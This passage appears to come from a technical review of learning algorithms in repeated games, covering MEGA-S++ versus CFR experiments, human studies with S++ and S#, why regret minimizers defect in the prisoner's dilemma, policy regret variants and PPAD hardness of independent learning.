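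The table shows each algorithm's average payoff per round over 500 rounds against a copy of itself that learned separately. MEGA-S++ is MEGA with a selection rule called S++.

| Both players use | Microgrid | Maze prisoner's dilemma | Block Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 17.6 | 7.0 | 18.0 |
| FolkEgal | 33.3 | 16.0 | 24.9 |
| MEGA-S++ | 32.2 | 15.8 | 23.3 |

CFR earned exactly the one-round equilibrium payoffs in the maze and the Block Game, so its failure on the microgrid was not specific to electricity. MEGA-S++ came close to FolkEgal in all three games even though it had to learn which strategy to use.

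### A short list is not enough

Besides testing self-play, Crandall paired ten algorithms with one another in each game. MEGA-S++ had the highest average over all pairings in every game, with 24.4 on the microgrid, 11.9 in the maze and 23.2 in the Block Game. CFR came second on the microgrid (21.2) and in the Block Game (20.8), and fourth in the maze. CFR led in the first 50 rounds of each game because its short-sighted solutions are easy to establish with almost any partner, while a compromise takes time to set up.

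Crandall simulated populations of algorithms over 100 generations and showed that CFR's good average depends on who else is playing. Algorithms that earned more than the population average became more common, and the rest declined. When interactions were long, MEGA-S++ became the most widely used algorithm in all three games and CFR was little used. A successful algorithm increasingly meets strong partners and copies of itself, and CFR does poorly against both. FolkEgal, by contrast, lost to weak partners early on but did well once they had disappeared. When interactions were short, FolkEgal was among the most used algorithms, as was CFR on the microgrid and in the Block Game.

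The results for MEGA-EXP3 are more of a problem for the idea of a short list. It had the same strategies as MEGA-S++ but chose among them with Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm with regret guarantees. It averaged 19.4 on the microgrid, 9.6 in the maze and 17.7 in the Block Game. On the microgrid and in the Block Game, it did worse than the plain model-based learner, one of the strategies on its list. After 500 rounds on the microgrid, MEGA-EXP3 was still spreading its choices widely, whereas MEGA-S++ mostly used two strategies, the model-based learner and FolkEgal.

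### How S++ chooses

Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, built S++ on the satisficing rule that did well in the maze. In S++, a player whose payoffs fall short of its aspiration level tends to switch to another complete strategy rather than another action. S++ also computes a "potential" for every strategy on the list, roughly the highest average payoff the strategy could be expected to earn, and considers only the strategies whose potential is at least as high as the aspiration level.

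The aspiration level α starts at the highest potential on the list. After n rounds with an average payoff of r̄, it becomes

α ← λⁿ α + (1 − λⁿ) r̄,

with λ = 0.99. In the prisoner's dilemma that Crandall used here, mutual cooperation pays 0.6 and mutual defection 0.2, while a lone defector gets 1 and its partner 0. The leaders' targets are worth 0.6 for steady cooperation, 0.5 for taking turns exploiting each other, 0.4 for alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and 0.2 for steady defection.

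Suppose the aspiration level is 0.6 and the player earns only 0.2 a round. The level takes 29 rounds to fall below 0.5, and until then the player doesn't consider the leader strategy that takes turns. If the partner starts cooperating before then, the player earns 0.6, which meets its aspiration, so it has no reason to switch. Two such players therefore try the best compromises first and stay with one that works.

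Exp3 and similar rules start by trying every strategy on the list. Crandall argues that this makes a player's behaviour incoherent to its partner, who then can't learn how to respond to any of the strategies. Some strategies also need to be played for a long time before they do well. In an example from the game of chicken, one strategy was best after 100 rounds but another was best after 1,000, because the partner needed many rounds to learn to accept what the second strategy offered.

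To test the filter, Crandall added it to four selection rules, including Exp3, and ran them in ten one-stage games against twelve partners. Without the filter, Exp3 was the worst of the four against every partner. With it, all four rules were, by round 1,000, earning on average within 0.05 of what the best single strategy on the list would have earned, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. S++ also has two safeguards, one that falls back on the security strategy after heavy losses and one that favours a best response that has been earning high payoffs. Removing them made little difference in most cases, so most of the improvement came from the filter.

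*Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) lets us compare the effect of the selection rule with that of the list of strategies. It ranks 25 algorithms on six measures, in 144 types of two-player, two-action games that lasted 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. S++ had an average rank of 1.2 with the full list and 6.1 with a simpler set of strategies. Exp3 averaged 17.2 with the full list and 20.9 with the simpler set. The full list improved the rank of both algorithms, but the selection rule made a larger difference.

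The same ranking shows that some learners with memory need many rounds to perform well. M-Qubed, which learned to cooperate in the maze, ranked between third and fifth on every measure in games of 50,000 rounds, but between 14th and 17th in games of 100 rounds.

### Playing with people

S++ learns fast enough to be tested with human partners. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment with 58 people, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Each played four one-stage games: the prisoner's dilemma, chicken, a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the players do best by taking turns winning, and a less familiar game with three actions each. Each game lasted 50 to 57 rounds. The participants saw both players' payoffs and earned money based on their own, but didn't know whether their partner was a person, S++, a model-based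 learner or a program similar to tit-for-tat.

Pairs of S++ players earned more than pairs of people in every game except chicken, where both copies spent the early rounds trying to exploit each other. With a human partner, S++ did about as well as people did with each other, which is a modest standard because many human pairs failed to find a good compromise within 50 rounds. The model-based learner did worse overall than both S++ and people, and two copies of it settled on defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Unlike the version on the microgrid, this one remembered the previous joint action and planned beyond the current round, but these abilities were not enough for the two copies to cooperate.

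Oudah and colleagues then had people play the maze and the Block Game for a little over 50 rounds each, without talking. They paired 12 people with CFR, 12 with MEGA-S++ and 24 with one another. In a second study with 48 new participants, a small robot spoke for MEGA-S++. In one condition it only commented on what had happened, and in the other it also announced plans, such as an offer to cooperate and a threat to punish. Pairs of people could talk freely. The table shows how many of the 12 pairings in each condition reached the best arrangement by round 50. The half points presumably stand for pairings that fell between two outcomes.

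| A person's partner | Maze: both cooperate | Block Game: alternate squares and triangles |
|---|---|---|
| CFR, silent | 0 | 0 |
| MEGA-S++, silent | 5 | 1.5 |
| MEGA-S++, comments only | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| MEGA-S++, comments and plans | 9.5 | 9 |
| Another person, silent | 3 | 2 |
| Another person, talking | 12 | 7 |

Announcing plans had a large effect, while commenting on the past had little. Talking may not explain the whole difference between the two studies, because only participants in the second knew whether their partner was a robot or a person. But the two robot conditions differed only in what the robot said, and successful pairings still rose from 5.5 to 9.5 in the maze and from 3.5 to 9 in the Block Game.

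This suggests that the main obstacle with people was agreeing on one of the many possible arrangements. Two copies of MEGA-S++ compute the same list of targets from the game's description, so they already agree on which few compromises are worth trying. A person has no such list and has to guess the other player's aim from its moves, so a spoken plan makes agreement much easier.

*Cooperating with Machines* extended this to two-way conversation. S# is a version of S++ that explains its current strategy with messages from a fixed set and favors strategies that fit the plans its partner proposes. In three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the final study, 66 participants played chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game without knowing who their partner was. Without messages, people did not cooperate very often with each other or with S#. Messages doubled the share of rounds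 with mutual cooperation for both kinds of pair.

Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, and more than a person paired with S#. Crandall and colleagues attribute this to two human habits. Many people deviated from cooperation after it was established, which almost always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizable portion broke some of their promises. They estimate that pairs of people would have done nearly as well as pairs of S# if everyone had behaved like S# in both respects. S# sticks with a successful compromise because of its aspiration level, and its actions usually match its messages because the messages describe the strategy it is already following.

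### What the players must know in advance

MEGA needs the complete rules of the game and both players' rewards before the first round, so it is not an independent learner in the usual sense. It learns which strategy to use from its own payoffs, but it has to plan for both players to build the strategies. Two households using it would have to tell each other what every appliance is worth to them, and either might gain by exaggerating.

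Information about the other player's payoffs may not have to be exact. Crandall also ran tournaments in 50 random one-stage games in which the players' estimates of each other's payoffs were typically off by 0.15 or 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. These errors greatly hurt algorithms that committed to a single target, but only slightly affected S++, because it could switch to another strategy when one did poorly. Even with these errors, the players had far more information than an ordinary Q-learner, which has none about its partner's rewards.

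Computing time is a smaller problem. A 500-round game on the microgrid took MEGA-S++ about 10 seconds and CFR 1 second, but in the maze MEGA-S++ took 190 seconds and CFR 930. The restriction to two players is more serious. A third household on the microgrid would add more joint actions to plan over and more ways to divide the gains. It would also be harder to punish one neighbour alone, since draining the battery to stop that neighbour's job could ruin the other's as well.

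## Why regret minimizers defect

CFR did poorly against copies of itself in all three of Crandall's games, even though it provably keeps a player's regret low, as designed. It did poorly because its measure of regret ignores how the other player would have reacted to different moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who both keep this regret low have to end up defecting.

### Regret against a recording

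External regret is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed choice, had the others' recorded actions stayed the same. If the player chose a_t in round t and the other player chose b_t, the external regret after T rounds is

R(T) = max_a Σ_t u(a, b_t) − Σ_t u(a_t, b_t),

where u is the player's payoff. An algorithm has "no regret" if R(T)/T shrinks to zero as the rounds go on.

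Suppose two tit-for-tat players meet in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, where mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its partner gets 0. Both cooperate in every round, so each earns 3T over T rounds. Constant defection against a recording of the partner's T cooperations would have earned 4T. Each player therefore has an external regret of T, the maximum possible in this game.

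A real tit-for-tat player would have answered the first defection with defection, so constant defection would have earned 4 once and 1 in each of the other T − 1 rounds, or T + 3 in total. Over 100 rounds, that is 103. The player earned 300 by cooperating, and the regret formula assigns 400 to constant defection.

Since defecting always earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, a player's external regret is the number of rounds in which it cooperated. A player can keep its regret low only by rarely cooperating, even with a partner who rewards cooperation.

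External regret is a sensible measure when nothing reacts to the player. In *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) give the example of weather prediction, since the weather doesn't depend on the forecast. They argue that the measure has no natural interpretation once the other side adapts.

### Where two regret minimizers end up

A coarse correlated equilibrium is a distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. If μ is the distribution, player 1's condition is

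E_μ[u₁(a, b)] ≥ E_μ[u₁(a′, b)] for every fixed action a′,

and player 2's is the same with the roles swapped. The players' actions may be correlated, as if both had seen the same traffic light. A player who deviates has to do so without seeing the light.

Let μ be the distribution that weights each joint action by how often it was played. A player's external regret divided by T is exactly what it would gain under μ by committing to its best fixed action. If every player's average regret goes to zero, μ therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* calls this the most useful result that multi-agent reinforcement learning has taken from game theory, because it identifies what self-play converges to.

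The prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium. If player 1 cooperates with probability c₁ under μ, it would gain exactly c₁ by always defecting, so c₁ must be zero. Player 2's probability of cooperating, c₂, must be zero for the same reason. Player 1's average payoff is 1 + 3c₂ − c₁, which approaches 1 as both probabilities approach zero.

Other games can have many coarse correlated equilibria, and some include actions that look just as irrational as cooperating. Gibson (2013), in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, gives an example in which the row player has three actions and the column player always gets zero. The row player's payoffs are:

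| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | 2 |
| **C** | −1 | 1 |

Low external regret rules out dominated actions in the prisoner's dilemma, but not in general. Here, B strictly dominates C, meaning that C gives the row player a lower payoff whatever the other player does. If the pair plays (A, a) half the time, (B, b) a quarter of the time and (C, b) a quarter of the time, the row player averages 1.25. The best fixed action, B, would average only 1, because the row player would lose the benefit of matching A with a.

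### Regret matching and CFR, step by step

In regret matching, a method by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, the player keeps a tally for each action. After each round, the player adds to each tally what that action would have earned minus what the player's mixed strategy earned. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its tally, counting negative tallies as zero.

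Suppose two regret matchers begin the prisoner's dilemma by cooperating with probability 0.5. On average, cooperating would have earned each player 1.5 and defecting 2.5, while the mixture earned 2. The tally for defecting becomes 0.5 and the tally for cooperating becomes −0.5, so both players defect with certainty in the second round. From then on, the tally for defecting stays at 0.5 and the tally for cooperating falls by 1 every round, so neither player cooperates again.

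How a regret matcher starts makes little difference in the long run. Its average regret is at most Δ√|A| / √T after T rounds, where Δ is the range of its payoffs and |A| is the number of actions. In this game, the bound is 4√2/√T, or about 0.057 after 10,000 rounds. A regret matcher therefore cooperates in fewer than 6% of those rounds, whoever its partner is.

CFR applies regret matching at every decision point of a sequential game. A decision point, or information set, groups together all the situations that the player can't tell apart. In each iteration, CFR goes through four steps:

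1. It computes the value of each decision point I under the players' current strategies σ, as if the player itself had steered towards I:

   v(I, σ) = Σ_z π_others(I) · π(I → z) · u(z)

In the formula for v(I, σ), z runs over the ways the game can end after I, π_others(I) is the probability that the other players' moves and chance lead to I, and π(I → z) is the probability of getting from I to z. If I contains several situations, CFR adds up their values. For each action a, CFR then computes the same value with a played for certain at I and subtracts v(I, σ). The difference is the counterfactual regret of a, which CFR adds to the tally for a at I. It then sets the next strategy at I by regret matching on the tallies.

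Player 2's choice in hour 22 on the microgrid illustrates these steps. Suppose there is enough electricity for Task 20, player 2 currently runs it half the time, and player 1's behaviour leads to this stage with probability 0.4. Running the task earns 5.7 and the current mixture earns 2.85, so the tally for running it rises by 0.4 × 2.85 = 1.14, and the tally for leaving it off falls by the same amount. Neither update takes the next morning into account, and in the next iteration player 2 runs Task 20 for certain.

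These local calculations are enough to control regret over the whole game. *Hindsight Rational Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* (Morrill, 2022) presents Zinkevich and colleagues' proof that a player's external regret is at most the sum of its positive local regrets. The average regret is then at most Δ|I|√|A| / √T, where |I| is now the player's number of decision points and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them.

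*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a common variant, CFR+, which resets negative tallies to zero after every update. An action that did badly long ago can then return quickly if it starts doing well. The reset doesn't produce cooperation in the one-round dilemma, because the tally for cooperating never rises. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) proves that regret matching with this reset reaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria in potential games, even if the players update in turn. A potential game is one where a single function tracks what any player gains by switching actions. The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, with the number of defectors as the function, so players who use this method are guaranteed to converge to defection.

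### What CFR guarantees outside poker

In two-player zero-sum games, players with low regret have average strategies that are close to a Nash equilibrium. If each player's average regret is at most ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy while the other keeps theirs. Gibson extends this to games that are nearly zero-sum. If the two payoffs always sum to within δ of zero, the bound becomes 2(ε + δ).

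The bound is uninformative in the prisoner's dilemma. Subtracting 2 from every payoff leaves the incentives unchanged and makes the two players' payoffs sum to 2, 0 or −2, so δ is 2. Even with zero regret, the bound then allows a player to gain up to 4 by switching, which is the game's whole payoff range. Games with a lot to gain from collaboration are necessarily far from having opposed interests.

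Gibson's main result is that regret matching stops playing strictly dominated actions after a finite number of rounds. It also stops playing actions that become dominated once the players have dropped others. CFR behaves similarly at the decision points of a sequential game if two conditions hold. First, the other players must keep reaching the decision point often enough, since otherwise the regret tallies there barely change. Second, cases where every tally at a decision point is zero or negative must become rare, because CFR then chooses arbitrarily. Gibson could not prove that the second condition always holds, but found in poker experiments that such cases became rarer over time.

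In poker, a designer wants the program to give up dominated actions. With a three-card deck, calling a bet with the lowest card is dominated because that card can't win. Gibson used the theorem to help explain why CFR does well in games with three players, and a program built with CFR won the three-player events of the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. In the prisoner's dilemma, the dominated action is cooperation, so by the same theorem two regret matchers will give it up.

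There is a further problem with what CFR outputs. It normally returns each player's average strategy separately, in "behavioural" form, with a set of probabilities for each decision point. Celli, Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games*, show how this can destroy coordination that the players had achieved. In their example, both players choose L or R:

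| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **L** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **R** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players alternate between both choosing L and both choosing R. Each earns 1 in every round and has no regret. But each player's average strategy is to choose L half the time, and two players who do this independently earn only 0.75 each. Either could get 1 by always choosing L, so the two averages together are not even a coarse correlated equilibrium. Averaging would damage any turn-taking arrangement in the same way, because it preserves how often each player goes first but not whose turn it is in a given round.

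Celli and colleagues propose two remedies, CFR-S and CFR-Jr. In each iteration of CFR-S, every player draws a complete plan for the game from its current strategy, and the algorithm records the combination of plans. The distribution of recorded combinations converges to the set of coarse correlated equilibria, but slowly, because of the random draws. CFR-Jr avoids the draws by converting each player's behavioural strategy into an equivalent distribution over complete plans in each iteration. It multiplies these distributions together and averages the resulting joint distributions across iterations.

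The conversion is the difficult part because the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of decision points. CFR-Jr starts from the probability with which the strategy reaches each possible ending. It picks the plan that can be given the most probability without exceeding what is left at any ending, subtracts that probability, and repeats until nothing is left. Each step uses up at least one ending, so it never uses more plans than there are endings. In a small three-player poker game with six card ranks, CFR-Jr came within 0.5% of the payoff range of an equilibrium in 13 seconds, while CFR-S took more than nine hours.

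CFR-Jr often found equilibria that were very good for the players as a group. It was tested on ten sets of card games and random games in which the players' interests were not exactly opposed. In nine sets, the players' total payoff was between 90% and 100% of the best that any coarse correlated equilibrium allows, and in the tenth it was 73%. Regret minimization therefore doesn't always lead to poor outcomes, but it does in the prisoner's dilemma because the only equilibrium there is mutual defection.

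Minimizing stricter kinds of regret doesn't help learners cooperate. Morrill shows that the joint play of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) satisfies a somewhat stronger condition than a coarse correlated equilibrium, but a player can still gain by following its usual strategy up to some point and then deviating. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors where one player also bets on whether the other will choose rock, these gains stopped shrinking as CFR continued. Morrill's thesis develops algorithms that remove them. But each added requirement rules out more outcomes, and mutual defection is already the only outcome allowed in the one-round dilemma.

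### Putting the repetitions into the tree

In Crandall's experiments, CFR worked on the tree of a single round. A designer could instead give CFR a tree of, say, ten consecutive rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a separate decision point for every history. This changes the calculation a great deal, because CFR holds the other player's *strategy* fixed when it compares actions, and in the larger tree that strategy includes reactions to earlier rounds.

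Constant defection against a fixed tit-for-tat player, for example, earns 4 + 9 = 13 over the ten rounds, while cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round earns 27 + 4 = 31. CFR on the ten-round tree would find the second plan, while CFR on the one-round tree defects from early on.

Low external regret no longer forces defection here either, even with only two rounds. Suppose that with probability 0.6 a shared signal tells both players to cooperate in the first round, and otherwise it tells both to defect. They cooperate in the second round if both obeyed, and both defect otherwise. Players who obey average 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 over the two rounds. A player who ignores the signal gets at most 5 by defecting first and at most 4.6 by cooperating first, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium with cooperation in the last round.

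CFR would not stay there, because it lowers regret at each decision point, not just over the whole game. It drops cooperation at every last-round decision point that the other player's moves keep reaching, and cooperation then unravels back to the first round, as in any prisoner's dilemma with a known end. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) cites the general result behind this. If the one-round game has a single Nash equilibrium, playing it in every round is the only equilibrium of the finitely repeated game that remains credible after every history.

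The larger tree therefore lets CFR cooperate with a partner whose strategy is fixed, but probably not with another CFR player. The tree also grows quickly. Ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma give each player 349,525 decision points, and each further round roughly quadruples that number. Without a known last round, cooperation need not unravel, but the tree is infinite. Keeping only the last few rounds of history makes it finite again, but breaks an assumption behind CFR's guarantees, that players never forget what they have seen and done.

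### Counting the other player's reaction

Another approach is to change the regret itself. In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, which compares the player's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned if the player had used it from the start and the other player had reacted:

P(T) = max_a Σ_t u_t(a, …, a) − Σ_t u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

Here u_t(a₁, …, a_t) is the player's payoff in round t after choosing a₁, …, a_t, including the effect of the other player's reactions. The table compares three ways of playing 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat.

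| Player's behaviour | Earnings | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Alternates, cooperating first | 203 | 50 | 97 |
| Always defects | 103 | 0 | 197 |

If the player cooperates in a share c of the rounds, its external regret is c per round and its policy regret is about 2(1 − c), so it can't keep both low. Arora and colleagues prove that this conflict can be unavoidable, using an opponent constructed for the purpose. An ordinary strategy like tit-for-tat can also cause it.

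They also prove that the conflict disappears when both players use no-regret algorithms that are "stable". An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few moves would hardly change its behaviour. Exp3, the bandit algorithm that did poorly in MEGA, is stable. If neither player reacts much to recent moves, ignoring those reactions adds little error to the regret calculation, so low external regret implies low policy regret.

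Two Exp3 players who drift into mutual defection have low standard regret and low policy regret, so low regret does not ensure collaboration. Neither player could have done better by cooperating for the last few rounds, because the other's behavior would hardly have changed. Arora and colleagues' version of policy regret replaces only a limited number of recent actions, so it also leaves out the gains from cooperating long enough for a slow partner to start cooperating too.

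Low policy regret enlarges the set of possible outcomes. Arora and colleagues define a policy equilibrium as a distribution over ways of reacting from which no player gains by switching to a fixed action, once the other player's reaction is included. Every coarse correlated equilibrium corresponds to a policy equilibrium, but some policy equilibria do not correspond to any coarse correlated equilibrium. In their example, the row player earns 0.75 from action a and 1 from action b if the column player chooses c, and nothing from either if the column player chooses d. The column player always gets 1, and responds to a with c and to b with d in the next round. Playing a forever is a policy equilibrium because switching to b for good would earn the row player 1 once and then nothing. Playing a forever earns the row player 0.75 a round, although its external regret is 0.25 a round.

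Under policy regret, mutual cooperation between tit-for-tat players counts as regret-free, but so does mutual defection between players who never react, and the measure does not favour the first over the second. Policy regret also compares a player's earnings only with what a fixed action would have earned. Taking turns is not a fixed action, so a player can have no policy regret and still have missed a profitable arrangement to alternate.

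### Repeated Policy Regret

Liu and colleagues address the last of these problems by letting the alternative be a full strategy that responds to history. Let U_T(π₁, π₂) be player 1's expected total payoff over T rounds, where π₁ and π₂ are the sequences of history-dependent strategies that the players use. Player 1's Repeated Policy Regret is then

R_T = max_{π̂₁ ∈ C} U_T(π̂₁, π₂) − U_T(π₁, π₂),

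where C is the set of alternatives allowed. (Liu and colleagues write it in terms of losses, but the content is the same.) A different choice in round 5 changes the history that the other player sees in round 6, and the measure follows the consequences through to round T.

Against tit-for-tat, the best alternative to steady cooperation is to defect only in the last round, because defecting earlier loses a player more in the next round than it gains. Two tit-for-tat players therefore have a Repeated Policy Regret of 1 however many rounds they play, whereas their external regret over T rounds is T.

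No algorithm can keep this regret low without restrictions on C and on the other player. Liu and colleagues identify three:

- The alternative strategy may change only slowly over time. Otherwise, in a game of guessing which side of a coin the opponent has chosen, it could be right every time with hindsight, and no real player could keep up.
- The alternative may not have perfect memory. If it did, it could use the length of the history as a clock and achieve the same thing with a single strategy that never changes.
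- The other player may not have perfect memory either. Otherwise, it could let the first round decide how it behaves forever, and the player would have no way to recover from a wrong first move.

Liu and colleagues make the last two precise by requiring the influence of the past to fade exponentially. If two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action after one history, divided by its probability after the other, must lie between 1 − γ^(L+1) and 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), for some γ below 1. This excludes exact tit-for-tat, whose probability of cooperating jumps between 0 and 1, and trigger strategies that punish forever without fail.

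They then give three algorithms. The first assumes an oracle, a subroutine that can solve hard optimization problems with many local optima. This algorithm shows that low regret is possible under roughly the conditions above, but it may be impossible to run in practice.

The second algorithm lowers a simpler quantity, Local Repeated Policy Regret, which covers changes to the strategy in one round at a time. The expected payoff is linear in a single round's strategy, so the player can improve that strategy by taking small steps along the slope and projecting each one back onto the allowed strategies. The regret bound includes the factor |A|^(m+1), where |A| is the number of joint actions and m is the number of past rounds considered. In the prisoner's dilemma with m = 3, this factor is 256.

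With two players, the guarantee for this second algorithm holds only if γ is at most 1/8. No event may then change the probability of an action by more than a factor of 8/7. With two actions, a player's probability of cooperating can fall by at most 1/15 in response to a defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, this lowers the defector's payoff by at most 3 × 1/15 = 0.2 in the next round and by very little afterwards, while defecting raises its payoff by 1 immediately. The guarantee thus covers only players who react too weakly to sustain cooperation in this game.

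The third algorithm lowers Repeated Policy Regret directly, provided the other players change their strategies slowly. It treats the last M rounds as the state of a stochastic game and optimizes over the long-run frequency of each combination of history and joint action. This optimization is manageable because the average payoff is linear in these frequencies. The memory condition is also milder, since players can react strongly to the last M rounds as long as they keep a minimum probability on every action. A tit-for-tat player who makes occasional random mistakes would qualify.

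But after each round, the algorithm needs information about how the others would have acted following every possible recent history, including those that didn't occur. An independent learner sees only what the others actually did, and impossibility results exist for learners with so little information.

### Stags and hares

Liu and colleagues tested the second algorithm on the stag hunt. The players get 1.0 each if both hunt the stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.8. In each of 10,000 runs, the players started from random strategies and made 100,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.01. Liu and colleagues tested players with memories of one, two and three rounds. They report that the players converged to hunting the stag more often, and they plot the average payoffs without listing the values.

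Hunting the stag is the better reply only if the partner does so with a probability above two thirds. As a rough baseline, two players without memory would both end up hunting the stag in 2/9 of runs, or about 22%, if they started from uniformly random probabilities and followed the slope of their own payoffs in very small steps. Their average payoff across all runs would be about 0.61, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

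However, the stag hunt involves fear but no greed, so hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium of a single round. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the algorithm can overcome the temptation to defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

Liu and colleagues explain the result by noting that their measure, Repeated Policy Regret, can lead to a larger set of equilibria than the one-round game has. The larger set explains why better outcomes are possible, but not why players would reach them more often. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always defect have a Repeated Policy Regret of zero, slightly lower than that of two tit-for-tat players. Liu and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that minimizing this regret can select good equilibria, at least in games with particular payoffs.

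## What no independent learner can guarantee

Two regret minimizers end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, but they reach an equilibrium quickly and without communicating. Researchers know of no efficient method that guarantees an equilibrium in games with many stages when players randomize independently, and there are good reasons to think none exists. Theorists have also proved limits on the more ambitious aims of cooperating with any partner who adapts and reaching the equilibrium with the highest total payoff.

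### Low regret when a round has many stages

An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the game's description. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. It includes finding a Nash equilibrium of a matrix game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in PPAD. Most researchers consider it very unlikely that such algorithms exist.

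*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) studies players who choose a policy for each round of a game with stages. A player's regret compares its total reward with that of the best single policy, which may depend on what happens during the round. The paper proves that if the players' policies depend only on the current stage, no efficient algorithm can give both players low regret in every two-player game of this kind, unless PPAD problems have efficient algorithms. Knowing the rules in advance doesn't help, and neither does letting one program choose both policies, as long as the players still randomize independently.

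Low regret is easier to achieve in a single matrix game, where a player who deviates to a fixed action must commit before seeing anything of the current round. In a game with stages, a player can respond to what it observes during the round, so low regret means it could gain almost nothing by doing so. In an example by Foster and colleagues, player 2 picks 1 or 2 at random in the first step and repeats its choice in the second. Player 1 earns 0.5 if player 2 picks 1 in the first step, and another 0.5 if the two players' choices match in the second. If player 1 ignores the first step, it averages 0.5 in total. If it infers player 2's choice from its own first reward, it always matches and averages 0.75.

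The proof relies on the same kind of inference. It uses a matrix game whose Nash equilibria are hard to find, and each round consists of many repetitions of that game. If an algorithm achieves low regret for both players over T rounds, it produces a list of T pairs of policies. One pair is then drawn at random, and one player is allowed to deviate. This player knows the list but not which pair was drawn, so it compares its partner's first moves with the list to predict the next ones, and plays the best reply to its prediction.

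If no pair on the list ever came close to a Nash equilibrium of the matrix, one player would gain a lot by deviating in this way, so its regret would be high. If regret is low, at least one pair must therefore play an approximate Nash equilibrium at some stage, and a computer could find it by checking the list entry by entry. An efficient low-regret learner would give an efficient way to find Nash equilibria. A longer list weakens this argument only slightly, because the number of steps needed to identify the pair grows only with the logarithm of T.

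This is consistent with CFR's guarantee of low regret in sequential games. CFR's bound grows with the number of decision points, and a game with a short description can have an enormous number of them when each history counts as a separate decision point.

Memory complicates the proof, because a partner who remembers could notice the deviation and punish it for the rest of the round. Foster and colleagues address this by adding a third player, the "kibitzer" (Yiddish for an onlooker who gives advice). The kibitzer names one of the other players and an action, and earns whatever that player would have gained by switching to it, at that player's expense. The others can't punish the kibitzer, because it can always give advice that earns it at least zero. Independent learning with three players therefore remains hard even if everyone has memory, under a slightly stronger assumption about PPAD.

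The question is open for two players with memory. They can threaten each other, which creates many more equilibria, and in 2005 Littman and Stone found an efficient way to compute one in repeated matrix games.

Foster and colleagues also show that if the players don't know the game, the number of observations needed for low regret grows exponentially with the number of players, even if computing time is unlimited. This result doesn't rely on any unproved assumption.

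The difficulty largely disappears if the players share a stream of random numbers, which two programs could get by starting from the same seed. In a method called V-learning, the players first learn separately and then use shared random numbers to choose which of their past policies to follow together. If they spend the first T^(2/3) of T rounds learning and the rest following the result, their total regret grows only in proportion to T^(2/3). So very little coordination is enough to reach an equilibrium efficiently, though not necessarily a good one.

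### Guaranteed but very slow

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) extended the hardness result to games in which later rewards count less. Assuming that the central PPAD problem takes exponential time, no efficient algorithm can bring independent learners close to a coarse correlated equilibrium in every such game, for any fixed discount factor. "Close" here means within an error that shrinks in inverse proportion to some power of the game's size.

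They also give an algorithm that achieves this without shared randomness or communication, though not efficiently. Each player adjusts its policy separately at every stage, in small steps towards the actions that have done well, and the steps are smallest at the beginning of the round. Early moves determine how often the players reach each later stage, so changing the early policies slowly keeps the learning problem at later stages fairly stable.

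For rounds of H steps without discounting, the average regret after T rounds shrinks in proportion to T^(−3/(3H+1)). Halving the guaranteed average regret takes about five times as many rounds when H is 2, and about 21 million times as many when H is 24, as in a day of hourly steps on the microgrid.

Discounting helps because the players can ignore everything beyond a certain point. With a discount factor of 0.9, they need to look 51 steps ahead to keep the error to 1% of the payoff range, and each further tenfold gain in accuracy adds only about 22 steps. The required number of rounds is then "quasi-polynomial", meaning that it's a power of the desired accuracy, with an exponent that grows slowly as the accuracy improves. Under the assumption about PPAD, this is roughly the best possible. It is still of no practical use as a guarantee, because for two players with two actions each and an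 error of 1%, the formula gives more than 10^400 rounds.

Actual play can converge much faster. Yorulmaz and colleagues ran the algorithm on four small games, including a three-player public-goods game, and its distance from equilibrium fell in all four within 1,000 rounds. After every round, each player learned exactly how much each of its actions was worth at every stage. In a second version, players saw only their own experience and kept each policy for 500 rounds to estimate these values. The distance fell again, but the guarantee for this version holds only if the players reach every stage often enough. The experiments measured only this distance, so we can't tell from them whether anyone contributed to the public good.

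### A partner designed to defeat the learner

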